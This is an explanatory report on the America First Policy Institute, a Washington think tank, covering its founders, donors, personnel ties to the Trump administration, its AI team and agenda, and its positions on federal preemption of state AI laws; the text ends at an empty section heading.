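# The America First Policy Institute and its positions on AI and technology

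## Who founded, staffs and funds the institute

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) is a conservative think tank in Washington. Veterans of Donald Trump's first administration launched it in April 2021, three months after he left office. Its staff publish policy papers, draft laws and executive orders, bring lawsuits and train people for government jobs, on issues from border security to school choice. AFPI set up an artificial intelligence team only in October 2025. By then several of its leaders had taken senior posts in Trump's second administration, which has contributed to a common claim that AFPI shapes the administration's AI policy.

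### Founders and legal status

Brooke Rollins, Larry Kudlow and Linda McMahon founded AFPI. Rollins had been acting director of the White House Domestic Policy Council, and Kudlow had directed the National Economic Council. McMahon, a former chief executive of the wrestling company WWE, had run the Small Business Administration. DeSmog's *The America First Policy Institute (AFPI)*, a critical profile that relies on reporting by the New York Times and Politico, traces the project to early 2020, when Rollins and Kudlow were writing an agenda for a second Trump term. After Trump lost, they continued the project and approached Tim Dunn, a Texas oil billionaire whom Rollins knew from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank she had once headed. Dunn and two other directors of that foundation, Cody Campbell and Tim Lyles, registered the institute. Rollins became president,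 McMahon chair and Kudlow vice chair.

AFPI is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a US tax category for charities and educational bodies. Donations to it are tax-deductible, and it need not publish its donors' names. In return, the law bars it from campaigning for or against candidates and limits how much it may lobby. On its 2024 tax return, which the data site Siviq reproduces, AFPI reported lobbying but no campaign activity. It may write policy for a future president and train his appointees, as long as it does not work to elect him.

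Election work is handled by AFPI's sister group, America First Works, a 501(c)(4), which is a type of nonprofit that may take some part in partisan politics. According to Axios' *America First Policy Institute's "100-year plan" for Trumpism* (2025), the two groups moved into the same Pennsylvania Avenue office in early 2025, when Ashley Hayek was both an executive vice president of AFPI and president of America First Works. AFPI's *2024 Impact Report* (2024) lists 5.7 million doors knocked by canvassers alongside AFPI's own counts of policy papers and court briefs.

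### People in government

AFPI's leaders describe what they built as a "policy and personnel pipeline". A pipeline can supply people who take government jobs, draft texts that officials sign or copy, or ideas that officials take up in their own words. A list of alumni is good evidence that people moved into government, but it doesn't show that texts or ideas did. Tracing a text requires comparing the draft with the finished order, which is possible for an AI order drafted at AFPI in 2024. Tracing an idea requires showing that AFPI had it early and that officials didn't get it somewhere else.

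In August 2024 Trump made McMahon co-chair of his transition team, alongside Howard Lutnick, head of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald. Waldman and Bravender (2024) reported in *Inside the other think tank orbiting Trump world* that the job gave her and her group a powerful role in setting policy, writing executive orders and hiring thousands of staff. The Heritage Foundation had spent two years seeking such a role through its Project 2025. AFPI had been running its own transition project since 2022, and it reported 469 trainees in its courses for political appointees.

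The jobs matter more than the papers because outside groups' carefully drafted plans are often dropped after an election, according to Heath Brown, a scholar of presidential transitions. He told the CNN reporters Tolan and Holmes, in *Conservative think tank laying groundwork for a second Trump term raised millions*, that the proposals can still work as auditions for a place among the president-elect's advisers.

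AFPI's latest tally comes from its interim president, Greg Sindelar (2026), in *AFPI Marks Fifth Anniversary, Highlighting a Year of Action and Results*. He counted more than 96 alumni who had entered the executive branch since the start of 2025, and six AFPI leaders who had joined the Cabinet. He named only Rollins and McMahon, but these six fit the count:

| Official | Role at AFPI | Post taken in 2025 |
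|---|---|---|
| Brooke Rollins | President and chief executive | Secretary of Agriculture |
| Linda McMahon | Chair of the board | Secretary of Education |
| Pam Bondi | Leader of its litigation work | Attorney General |
| Scott Turner | Chair, Center for Education Opportunity | Secretary of Housing and Urban Development |
| Lee Zeldin | Chair, China Policy Initiative | Administrator, Environmental Protection Agency |
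| John Ratcliffe | Co-chair, Center for American Security | Director, Central Intelligence Agency |

The table does not show whether all six were still in office in late 2026. Sindelar described Rollins and McMahon as sitting secretaries in April 2026, but for the other four the table gives only the post each took at the start of the term. Kevin Hassett, who sat on AFPI's board in 2023 and 2024, also joined the White House as director of the National Economic Council.

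Counts of AFPI's staff vary by source. In August 2024 its spokeswoman described a team of nearly 200 policy experts, including nine former Cabinet members. But AFPI reported 81 employees and 50 volunteers on its 2022 tax return, 94 employees for 2023 (the figure in Cause IQ's *America First Policy Institute*) and 105 for 2024. Sindelar's figure for April 2026 was more than 250 "team members". The larger numbers presumably include part-time fellows, volunteers and people in the state chapters. An "AFPI alumnus" may therefore have run the institute full time, as Rollins did, or had a looser tie, like McMahon, who as chair was unpaid and worked about five hours a week.

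The Daily Herald's *Trump allies urge focus on workers as White House boosts AI development*, a Washington Post report from November 2025, attributes the White House's approach largely to staff with deep ties to the technology industry. It names three officials who ran AI policy, none of whom came from AFPI. David Sacks, the AI and crypto "czar", was a venture capitalist who kept investing while he held the post. Michael Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data, and Sriram Krishnan had been a general partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. More junior officials might have come from AFPI, since Sindelar gave a total but not a list.

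The best-documented personal link between AFPI and the White House's AI work is Dean Ball, who was a senior AI adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy before he joined AFPI in October 2025. AFPI has also hired people from the administration who worked in other fields. In June 2026, *Senior ICE, DOJ, White House Officials Join America First Policy Institute* (Gillespie, 2026) announced three such hires, including Todd Lyons, who had just stepped down as acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

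### Money and donors

AFPI's income more than tripled in its first four years. The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from ProPublica's *America First Policy Institute*, a database of tax filings, and the 2024 figures come from the tax return on Siviq.

| Year | Total revenue | Contributions | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $14.2 million | $14.9 million | $10.8 million |
| 2022 | $23.6 million | $23.1 million | $22.3 million |
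| 2023 | $27.3 million | $28.7 million | $22.9 million |
| 2024 | $51.1 million | $50.8 million | $37.9 million |

Contributions exceed total revenue in two of the years because AFPI booked a net loss on its fundraising events, and the tax form subtracts that loss from revenue. Press reports use both columns, so some say AFPI took in "almost $15 million" in 2021 and others say $14.2 million. The big jump came in 2024, the year Trump won. AFPI ended that year with net assets of $22.5 million, up from $9.1 million.

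In its early years, AFPI got a large share of its money from very few donors. Waldman and Bravender found that a single organisation supplied more than a fifth of its revenue in 2021. For 2022, Tolan and Holmes found an auditor's report, filed by AFPI in New Mexico, that attributed about 31% of the year's contributions, or more than $7 million, to one individual. AFPI's spokesman declined to name the donor, but said that 44,000 people had given since 2021 and that "donors do not dictate the policy priorities or work of our experts". Jack Beermann, a law professor at Boston University, objected that with anonymous money "you don't know who's beholden to who and for what". Neither man's point can be checked while the names are secret. On its 2024 return, AFPI identified large donors by number instead of name, citing NAACP v. Alabama, a 1958 Supreme Court case on the right to associate in private.

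Some backers can still be traced, because private foundations and other grant-making charities must report the grants they make. Grantable's *America First Policy Institute Inc*, a compilation of those reports, shows $26.0 million from 64 grantmakers between 2021 and 2025. That is a little over a fifth of the $117 million or so that AFPI collected in contributions from 2021 to 2024. The largest are these:

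- the Pentecost Foundation, $6.5 million
- DonorsTrust, $4.7 million
- the Herche Family Foundation, $1.5 million
- the Greater Washington Community Foundation, $1.2 million
- the Searle Freedom Trust, $1.2 million

Some of the donors are not named even in this list. DonorsTrust manages donor-advised funds, accounts through which people can give without their names appearing. Its president told NOTUS that anonymity was one of the benefits, according to *Brooke Rollins Got a Huge Bonus From a Pro-Trump Think Tank*.

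Several known backers share a name with a board member. In 2024 the ten directors were McMahon, Kudlow, Dunn, Campbell, Hassett, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, Goya Foods chief executive Bob Unanue, the Florida philanthropist Trish Duggan, the Florida entrepreneur Mark Pentecost, and David Herche. Foundations with the names Pentecost, Herche and Dunn gave at least $8.35 million of the traceable money. Trump's leadership PAC, a political fund he controlled, gave $1 million in 2021 and had given nothing more as of late 2023. Tolan and Holmes reported that some of his advisers had by then come to resent AFPI's fundraising, because they thought donations attracted by Trump's name should go to his campaign.

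AFPI's payments to Rollins have also drawn criticism. AFPI paid her $809,000 in 2024, including a $300,000 bonus, six times the previous year's. Her government disclosure form, which also covered the first eight days of 2025, listed nearly $1.1 million from AFPI. Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center told NOTUS that a further payment in January, if there was one, would look "a lot like a golden parachute". He acknowledged that other AFPI executives also received larger bonuses that year, which makes the pattern less clear. AFPI responded that its board awards bonuses for exceptional work.

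### Leadership after Rollins

With Rollins and McMahon in the Cabinet, AFPI appointed new leaders in March 2025. *AFPI Expands Leadership Team to Further Advance the America First Movement* (2025) announced Sindelar as interim president and chief executive. He had been chief executive of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, Rollins's former think tank, since 2021. Two members of Trump's first Cabinet, Chad Wolf (acting Homeland Security secretary) and David Bernhardt (Interior secretary), became executive vice presidents.

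Sindelar's title still included "interim" in April 2026, and it does on a more recent version of AFPI's leadership page. That page lists Kudlow, who was still vice chair in September 2025, as chair of the board, and Martin Gillespie, long the chief fundraiser, as executive director. It does not list Wolf or Bernhardt among the executives.

### The AI team and its $10 million

AFPI announced its AI staff on 15 October 2025 in *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah and an Air Force veteran, became chair. Yusuf Mahmood became policy director. He had clerked for Senator Todd Young and worked part-time on AI policy at the research organisation RAND while finishing law school at Harvard. He later testified to Congress for AFPI. Ball joined as a fellow ("visiting" in one paragraph of the release, "senior" in another). Shea Throckmorton,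 a former aide to Senator Bill Hagerty, was to run campaigns.

Stewart said the team's approach "takes inspiration from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan", which in July 2025 set out about ninety federal actions. The administration had therefore settled much of its AI policy before AFPI had a dedicated AI staff. AFPI could have influenced that policy earlier, but not through this team.

On 24 November 2025 AFPI announced "Winning the AI Race", a three-year, $10 million initiative, and published its America First AI Agenda the same day. AFPI called the money the conservative movement's most significant investment in AI policy, workforce development and technology leadership. It averages about $3.3 million a year, less than a tenth of what AFPI spent in 2024. The full $10 million is a tenth of the $100 million political fund that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz launched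 in 2025 to oppose candidates who back AI rules the two men consider burdensome.

The initiative's funders are not public, and AFPI named none when it announced the money. Donors sometimes earmark gifts to AFPI. In 2024, for example, DonorsTrust passed along $1.4 million for a veterans' initiative and $1 million for election work. None of the recent grants that Grantable itemises is for AI, but nearly all date from 2024, before the initiative existed, so they are weak evidence that no donor has earmarked money for it. AFPI's 2025 tax return is unlikely to identify the initiative's funders if it again replaces donors' names with numbers.

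Stewart was still speaking as chair in November 2025, but by 15 September 2026 AFPI was calling Michael Faulkender its chair of AI and Emerging Technology. Faulkender is an economist who had been AFPI's chief economist before he served as deputy Treasury secretary in 2025. Mahmood was still director in June 2026, when AFPI issued his response to a new executive order on AI. Joel Thayer has joined as a senior fellow, and AFPI published his comments on two lawsuits against Meta in August 2026. He is a technology and telecoms lawyer who also heads the Digital Progress Institute and once clerked for Ajit Pai at the Federal Communications Commission, according to Vanderbilt University's *Joel Thayer*.

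## From the 2024 draft executive order to the 2025 AI agenda

AFPI published on AI more than two years before it had an AI team. In May 2023 Robert Law (2023), in *Congress Explores ChatGPT and Artificial Intelligence. Will America First Solutions Prevail?*, reported on a Senate hearing for AFPI's homeland security and immigration centre. He described options ranging from no regulation to micromanagement, and rejected both extremes. He argued that too little regulation had already done harm, citing a fake image of the Pentagon on fire that spread on Twitter while the S&P 500 fell by 0.3%, and that too much would give China an advantage. Witnesses at the hearing had proposed a government licence for powerful systems, an agency to approve AI products before release, and European-style tiers of risk. Law thought it premature to endorse any of them. AFPI therefore had a general view of AI regulation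 but few specific policies when President Biden acted five months later.

### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (2023) on 30 October 2023. Most of it consisted of instructions to federal agencies, on subjects from visas for AI researchers to discrimination in housing. Its main demands on AI developers rested on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" had to keep the government informed of:

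- their training plans, and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find dangerous flaws

A dual-use foundation model was a large, general-purpose model that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster of that speed would need about twelve days to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold.

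These duties required companies to report, but the section that created them did not require a licence or give the government power to stop a release. Elsewhere in the order, though, Biden told officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure such as power grids, which gave critics some basis for expecting heavier regulation to follow.

Biden's AI order had many critics from the start. On the day he signed it, the trade group NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called it a "knee-jerk reaction", The Washington Times (2023) reported. The conservative group Americans for Prosperity (2023) objected the same day to "such a broad expansion of government oversight".

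AFPI's fullest objections came two years later, after Trump had revoked the order. In December 2025 Mahmood and Burtell called the order "burdensome" in *An America First Federal AI Framework*. AFPI made its specific charges in its *America First AI Agenda* (2025), accusing the Biden administration of holding back American AI by attacking open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), ceding global standards to foreign governments, and failing to support market-based ways of making AI reliable. AFPI cites only the order itself for these charges.

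The order's text does not support the charge about open-weight models. Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public on such models and report back, noting "substantial benefits to innovation" as well as security risks. A developer reading the order in 2023 could reasonably have worried, because the consultation covered possible regulation. But the department published its report on 30 July 2024 and found no need for restrictions at that point, according to Fortune (2024).

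The other two charges are harder to settle. Biden explicitly aimed for American leadership on global AI safeguards, so the charge of "ceding" is a judgement about results, and AFPI offers no evidence of those. On reliability, he ordered testing guidelines and government test facilities. AFPI's main remedy in the Agenda, federal research funding, is no more market-based than those measures.

### The draft order of July 2024

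On 17 July 2024, during the Republican convention, the Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described a possible replacement, a draft executive order that the newspaper had seen. The draft included a section titled "Make America First in AI". It would have launched a series of "Manhattan Projects", named after the programme that built the atomic bomb, to develop military technology. It would also have required an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure AI systems from foreign adversaries.

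The evidence that AFPI employees were involved in the draft comes from one anonymous source, a "person familiar with the matter" who spoke to the Post. AFPI's spokeswoman, Hilton Beckham, replied that the document was not the organisation's "official position" but an example of the thousands of policy ideas it received each month. In that statement, she did not deny that employees had worked on it. Some involvement is plausible, because drafting executive orders was part of AFPI's work. Waldman and Bravender found that AFPI claimed on its website at the time to have begun more than 50 draft orders and to have another 100 in development. It is unknown how many AFPI employees worked on the AI draft, or whether they wrote it or only commented on it.

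The Trump campaign did not adopt the draft. It sent the Post a link to an older blog post, which warned that no policy announcement was official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of his campaign.

### AFPI and Project 2025

The Heritage Foundation was drafting AI policies at the same time, as part of Project 2025. Its 900-page blueprint drew on more than 100 conservative groups. AFPI's equivalent was about 250 pages. Waldman and Bravender found that the two plans had similar energy priorities, though AFPI's were far less specific. Both groups also planned to make career officials easier to fire.

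AFPI and Project 2025 differed most in their relations with Trump. He said he had "no idea who is behind" Project 2025, and his campaign officials celebrated when its director was forced out. Newt Gingrich, who is not a neutral source because he sits on AFPI's board, told Waldman and Bravender that AFPI had fared better because its leaders understood that their job was "to develop policies for him, not to try to sell him on their policies". Gingrich meant this as praise, but it makes AFPI's influence on Trump harder to establish. If AFPI writes what it expects Trump to want, similarities between its papers and his policies may show only that it predicted him well.

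AFPI and Heritage took similar positions on AI research and China. Project 2025 included policies to spur U.S. AI research and limit China's access to the technology, according to the Post. The draft order emphasized military projects and security against foreign adversaries, and AFPI later called for tighter export controls. Heritage's staff were warier of talking to Beijing. *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI* (Frederick and Denton, 2023) argued that working with China would let its Communist Party write "the rules of the road". AFPI also wants to keep China from setting standards, but its Agenda allows for bilateral talks on dangerous uses of AI.

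The draft order and Project 2025 differed more over large technology companies, at least in 2024. Brendan Carr's Project 2025 chapter on the Federal Communications Commission made reining in Big Tech a goal. The draft order would have let industry lead the checking of its own models, and the Post judged that it would favour Silicon Valley investors and companies. Military contractors such as Anduril, Palantir and Scale stood to gain from its defence projects. By November 2025 AFPI had moved much closer to Carr's tone, warning in the Agenda that Silicon Valley must not "poison our kids with slop and smut".

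### Did the draft shape the AI Action Plan?

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered officials to write an AI plan, and the White House published it on 23 July. The table compares the draft, as the Post described it, with the revocation and the plan. The plan's text is from *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

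| Draft order, July 2024 | What the administration did in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A new approach in place of Biden's | Revoked Executive Order 14110 | Adopted |
| Immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" | Told agencies to find and revise or repeal rules that hinder AI, and to review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden | Adopted and widened |
| "Industry-led" agencies to evaluate models | Gave federal bodies, chiefly in the Commerce Department, the lead on evaluation | Changed |
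| "Industry-led" agencies to secure AI systems | Gave federal agencies the lead here too | Changed |
| "Manhattan Projects" for military technology | Planned a defence-led research programme on understanding and controlling AI, and regular reviews of military AI adoption | Loose match at most |

The items that match are the ones that almost every opponent of Biden's order wanted. If officials had worked from the draft, one would expect to see traces of its unusual ideas, but those changed or faded. Companies appear in the plan as partners, for example in a consortium on measuring AI, but they do not run the agencies. Stephanie Pell observed in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025) that security work would fall to bodies such as the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Trump did launch a large AI programme,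 the Genesis Mission, in November 2025, but the White House presented it as a programme for scientific discovery, according to the list of orders and fact sheets on the government site *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*.

When the White House asked the public for ideas in February 2025, it said the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering innovation, according to *Comments Received in Response to* from NITRD, the federal office that helped collect the responses. This one phrase is close to the draft's wording, but deregulators of all kinds use similar language.

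The Republican platform of July 2024 had a clearer influence. In it, the party promised to repeal Biden's order and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump's order of 23 January 2025 listed "human flourishing" among its purposes, and the plan has a section on free speech. Trump's pledge to repeal Biden's order predated the platform, however. The Washington Times (2024) reported that by mid-November 2024 he had been promising to revoke it for nearly a year, which puts his pledge months before the draft came to light.

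Technology investors were pressing for the same thing, and some of them, along with start-ups, had complained that Biden's order stifled innovation. In the weeks before the draft appeared, Trump went on *All-In*, a podcast hosted by a group of technology investors, and attended a fundraiser at the home of one of the hosts, David Sacks. Trump told the hosts that Silicon Valley "geniuses" had explained how much energy AI would need. Sacks later became the White House's AI czar, so this group had a far more direct way to influence the plan than AFPI did.

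The White House also received 10,068 responses to its request for ideas for the plan, and Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several think tanks among the respondents. Dean Ball played "a key role" in drafting the plan at the White House, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025). He rejoined that foundation, a separate think tank where he had worked before, in August 2025. He became a fellow at AFPI only that October, after his work on the plan, although his career is sometimes taken as a sign of AFPI's reach. In 2026 he took a job at OpenAI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026).

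The public evidence that AFPI influenced the plan is weak. No one has identified a passage or unusual idea in it that demonstrably came from AFPI. Linda McMahon, then AFPI's chair, helped run Trump's transition in late 2024, which is some evidence of influence, and advice given in that period would leave few public traces.

### The argument of the America First AI Agenda

AFPI published the Agenda four months after the plan and described it in the announcement as "in alignment with the work already begun by the Trump Administration". Besides Mahmood and Ball, the Agenda lists one other staff member, analyst Matthew Burtell, who had worked on AI for Senator Cynthia Lummis.

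The Agenda opens with two approaches that AFPI calls "failing". One is onerous regulation, which AFPI compares to the environmental movement. It blames that movement for ruining American leadership in nuclear power in the 1970s, and warns that the same instincts applied to AI could let China dominate the century. The other is "blind optimism", meaning faster AI development with no guardrails. AFPI argues that Americans will not adopt AI widely until it deserves their trust, and that sexualised chatbots, political bias and mass job losses would destroy that trust. It also warns about "transhumanist" leaders, whom it accuses of rejecting the inherent worth of human beings.

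This is a more detailed version of Law's middle position from 2023, so AFPI did not simply copy it from the Action Plan. The case against regulation relies on a history of nuclear power for which AFPI gives no sources, though it does give them for most of the Agenda's factual claims. The claim that adoption "cannot occur" without trust is also too strong, since AFPI itself complains that children already use chatbots that nobody should trust. AFPI needs to claim only that scandals could provoke a backlash and slow adoption.

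AFPI derives its proposals from four principles:

- **American Leadership**: the country must outpace the world in AI.
- **Human Dignity**: AI must put humanity and American values first.
- **American Security**: the government must defend the homeland and the American people.
- **Government Efficiency and Readiness**: agencies must use AI to cut waste, and prepare for what it can do.

Most of the binding rules AFPI proposes for American AI companies fall under Human Dignity, where it calls for child safety and transparency requirements. Elsewhere it mostly proposes incentives, studies, pilot projects and voluntary guidance, and gives no cost estimates for them.

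### Energy, open models and schools

AFPI's boldest energy proposal is a "Gold Permit" that would replace all federal permitting requirements for high-priority infrastructure. Congress set many of those requirements by law, so a president could not create such a permit alone. AFPI does not define "high-priority", so it is unclear how many projects would avoid normal review. AFPI also wants states to repeal their own versions of the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it.

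Other energy proposals are meant to protect households from higher bills. Developers who supply their own power for data centres would get faster permits, and data centres that agree to use less electricity when the grid is strained would be connected sooner. The government would also keep an emergency reserve of transformers and gas turbines. AFPI was following the administration, since Trump had signed an order in July 2025 to speed up data-centre permits. Writing for Brookings, Mark Muro credited the Action Plan with tackling energy and permitting aggressively, but faulted it for treating environmental rules as mere obstacles when they exist to manage real trade-offs. His criticism applies even more strongly to the Gold Permit.

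On support for open-source AI, AFPI differs less from the Biden and Trump administrations than its rhetoric suggests. It would give open-source developers priority access to computing power through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal programme that shares computing and data with researchers, to help "Little Tech" compete with the largest companies. Biden ordered the programme's pilot in Executive Order 14110, which AFPI accuses of attacking open models. The Action Plan also builds on the pilot, and proposes a financial market in computing power so that start-ups need not sign long contracts with the big cloud companies.

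AFPI wants the government to track how teachers and pupils use AI, and to study what works. Universities would set up "Responsible AI Tutor Prototyping Centers" with local school districts. School standards would cover AI literacy, including how to use AI, how it works and how to build it. These proposals are cautious compared with the same document's promise to free children from "woke curricula in dysfunctional public schools". Trump had already signed an order on AI education in April 2025. In medicine, AFPI wants the government to open more of its datasets to AI researchers.

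### Workers and government

AFPI names large-scale job displacement as one of the great harms AI could do. Its modest remedies are better statistics on the skills employers want, more vocational training and apprenticeships, and voluntary guidance on the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The Agenda compares AI to illegal immigrant labour and promises to protect workers from "being replaced by incompetent, unreliable AI", but it doesn't address replacement by competent AI. Employers are more likely to replace people with agents that are reliable, so guidance that improves reliability could speed up displacement. The Action Plan goes further, with money for rapid retraining of displaced workers and a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on jobs.

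AFPI wants the government to use AI to "replace unneeded bureaucrats". Federal departments would compete to cut red tape with AI, and leaderboards would rank them. Public and veterans' hospitals could bring in AI engineers to automate their administration, and schools and colleges would get a similar pilot. AFPI would also let agencies hire AI specialists under special authorities that bypass much of the usual process, and buy AI systems faster, including through single-supplier contracts awarded without competition. Such contracts tend to favor large, established vendors, which is at odds with AFPI's aim of helping Little Tech.

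AFPI accepts that people must be able to trust the government's use of AI, and writes that this use must not harm privacy or civil rights. None of the proposals in the Agenda's section on government AI would enforce these requirements. AFPI promised detailed plans for each policy area, and in April 2026 it published an issue brief on government use of AI, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

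## State AI laws, political bias and child safety

Several states passed binding AI rules on transparency and child safety, the main kinds AFPI wants, but Congress did not. Whether those state laws last depends on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, and a federal agency can do so under powers Congress gave it, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone.

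Trump therefore used indirect means in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission were to consider how federal rules could override state ones.

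### AFPI's argument

AFPI welcomed the order a day later, in a statement by Mahmood (2025), *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework*. On 17 December Mahmood and Burtell published the full argument:

1. Conflicting state laws burden American developers and cede ground to China.
2. Some state laws, above all Colorado's, push models towards ideological outputs, because developers bias their models to avoid liability for unequal effects on different groups.
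3. Transparency laws differ in kind, because they do not tell companies "what values to embody or what outputs to produce". Child-safety laws protect families without imposing an ideology.
4. Federal lawsuits and funding conditions should therefore hit "only the most egregious state excesses".
5. Congress should set national standards that build on good state laws, such as those of Utah and Arkansas.

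Mahmood and Burtell give no compliance costs to support the first step of their argument, that fifty different state laws are a burden, and they name no company that a state law has slowed down. The same reasoning would also apply to state transparency laws, including the ones AFPI praises. AFPI's answer is a federal standard at least as strong as the state laws, which works only if Congress passes one.

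The third step is sound for transparency laws but weaker for child-safety laws, which often do dictate outputs. AFPI itself would forbid chatbots from discussing suicide or sex with minors. It can reasonably hold that protecting children is a better reason to restrict a model than preventing unequal outcomes, but that is a judgement about which aims are legitimate, and Colorado's legislators made a different one.

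### The laws of four states

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) explains that Colorado's 2024 law aimed to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. It covered AI systems that play a large part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unlawful unequal effects on different groups. In his order, Trump warned that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results". Mahmood and Burtell wrote more definitively that such laws compel companies to build diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ideology into AI.

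This view has some basis. If a lender's model predicts defaults accurately and people in one group default more often, the model will reject more of them. A lender afraid of being sued might then adjust the scores until the gap closes, making them less accurate. But the law did not require equal results, and checking for unequal effects can also reveal that a model underrates a group because of poor data. Correcting that error makes the model more accurate. Most of AFPI's complaints about "woke" AI concern what chatbots tell people about politics or history, which the law barely affected.

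Colorado has since repealed it. The replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026 and requires compliance from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS found that the new law focuses more on the real-world outcomes of AI systems and less on the technology itself. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the old law in April, and enforcement was still suspended in October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. State officials held a hearing on draft rules that month. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses would get the final rules only shortly before they took effect, and that the state had published no estimate of the costs. In July,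 a federal proposal against ideological state laws still singled out Colorado's repealed ban on algorithmic discrimination, as Sequeira (2026) showed in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

AFPI praises Utah and Arkansas without naming any statute, so it is unclear which laws it means. Utah requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, and in 2025 it passed rules for mental-health chatbots and an app store law. Arkansas outlawed AI-generated sexual images of children in 2025. Utah's disclosure rule fits AFPI's distinction well. The Arkansas ban clearly restricts outputs, though hardly anyone objects to it.

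It is harder to tell where AFPI stands on California's frontier AI law, SB 53, because AFPI's December paper does not mention it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish whistleblowers.

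In March 2026, AFPI's *AI Transparency* asked Congress for much the same things as California's law, including whistleblower protection and the publication of safety plans, test results and security incidents. It goes further than California by calling for a "system specification", a public document setting out the values and behaviour a developer is aiming for. By its own reasoning, AFPI should consider California's law a good one.

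### Disclosure rules under Executive Order 14365

Mahmood and Burtell praise as appropriate the order's focus on laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs". They do not quote the other half of the instruction, in which Trump told the Commerce Department to identify laws that may force AI companies to make disclosures or reports that violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

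A lawful disclosure rule should pass that test, so the order does not rule out transparency laws altogether. Trump also told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard, which could give AFPI what it wants. However, that standard would override conflicting state laws and might be weaker than they are. When Trump's advisers propose legislation to Congress, they must spare state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. Transparency is not on that list, although Trump left room for additions. Even the child safety exemption applies only to the proposal and does not stop the task force from suing.

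### The moratorium and the National Policy Framework

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Several Republican senators called it a "giveaway to Big Tech", according to Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025), and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. AFPI had no AI team at the time, and neither its Agenda nor its December paper mentions the ban. The December paper's argument is hard to reconcile with a blanket ban, which would have removed the state protections that AFPI wanted to keep.

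The White House published the proposal that Trump had ordered, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 20 March 2026. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws against fraud or child abuse, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The bar on regulating development would probably override much of California's law.

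AFPI praised the White House's Framework the same day. In *National Framework Will Help Ensure American AI Dominance*, Mahmood (2026) said that it "includes America First recommendations" and preserves "key areas of state sovereignty". He listed its measures on children, energy bills, workers, censorship and national security. He did not mention that it departs from AFPI's advice by not requiring developers to disclose anything about their models. AFPI had asked for such a requirement in November and December, and had announced its transparency paper four days before it praised the Framework.

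Two later drafts in Congress are closer to AFPI's position. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

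Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. By then, some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, but CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* described the legislation as stuck.

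### From censorship to "woke AI"

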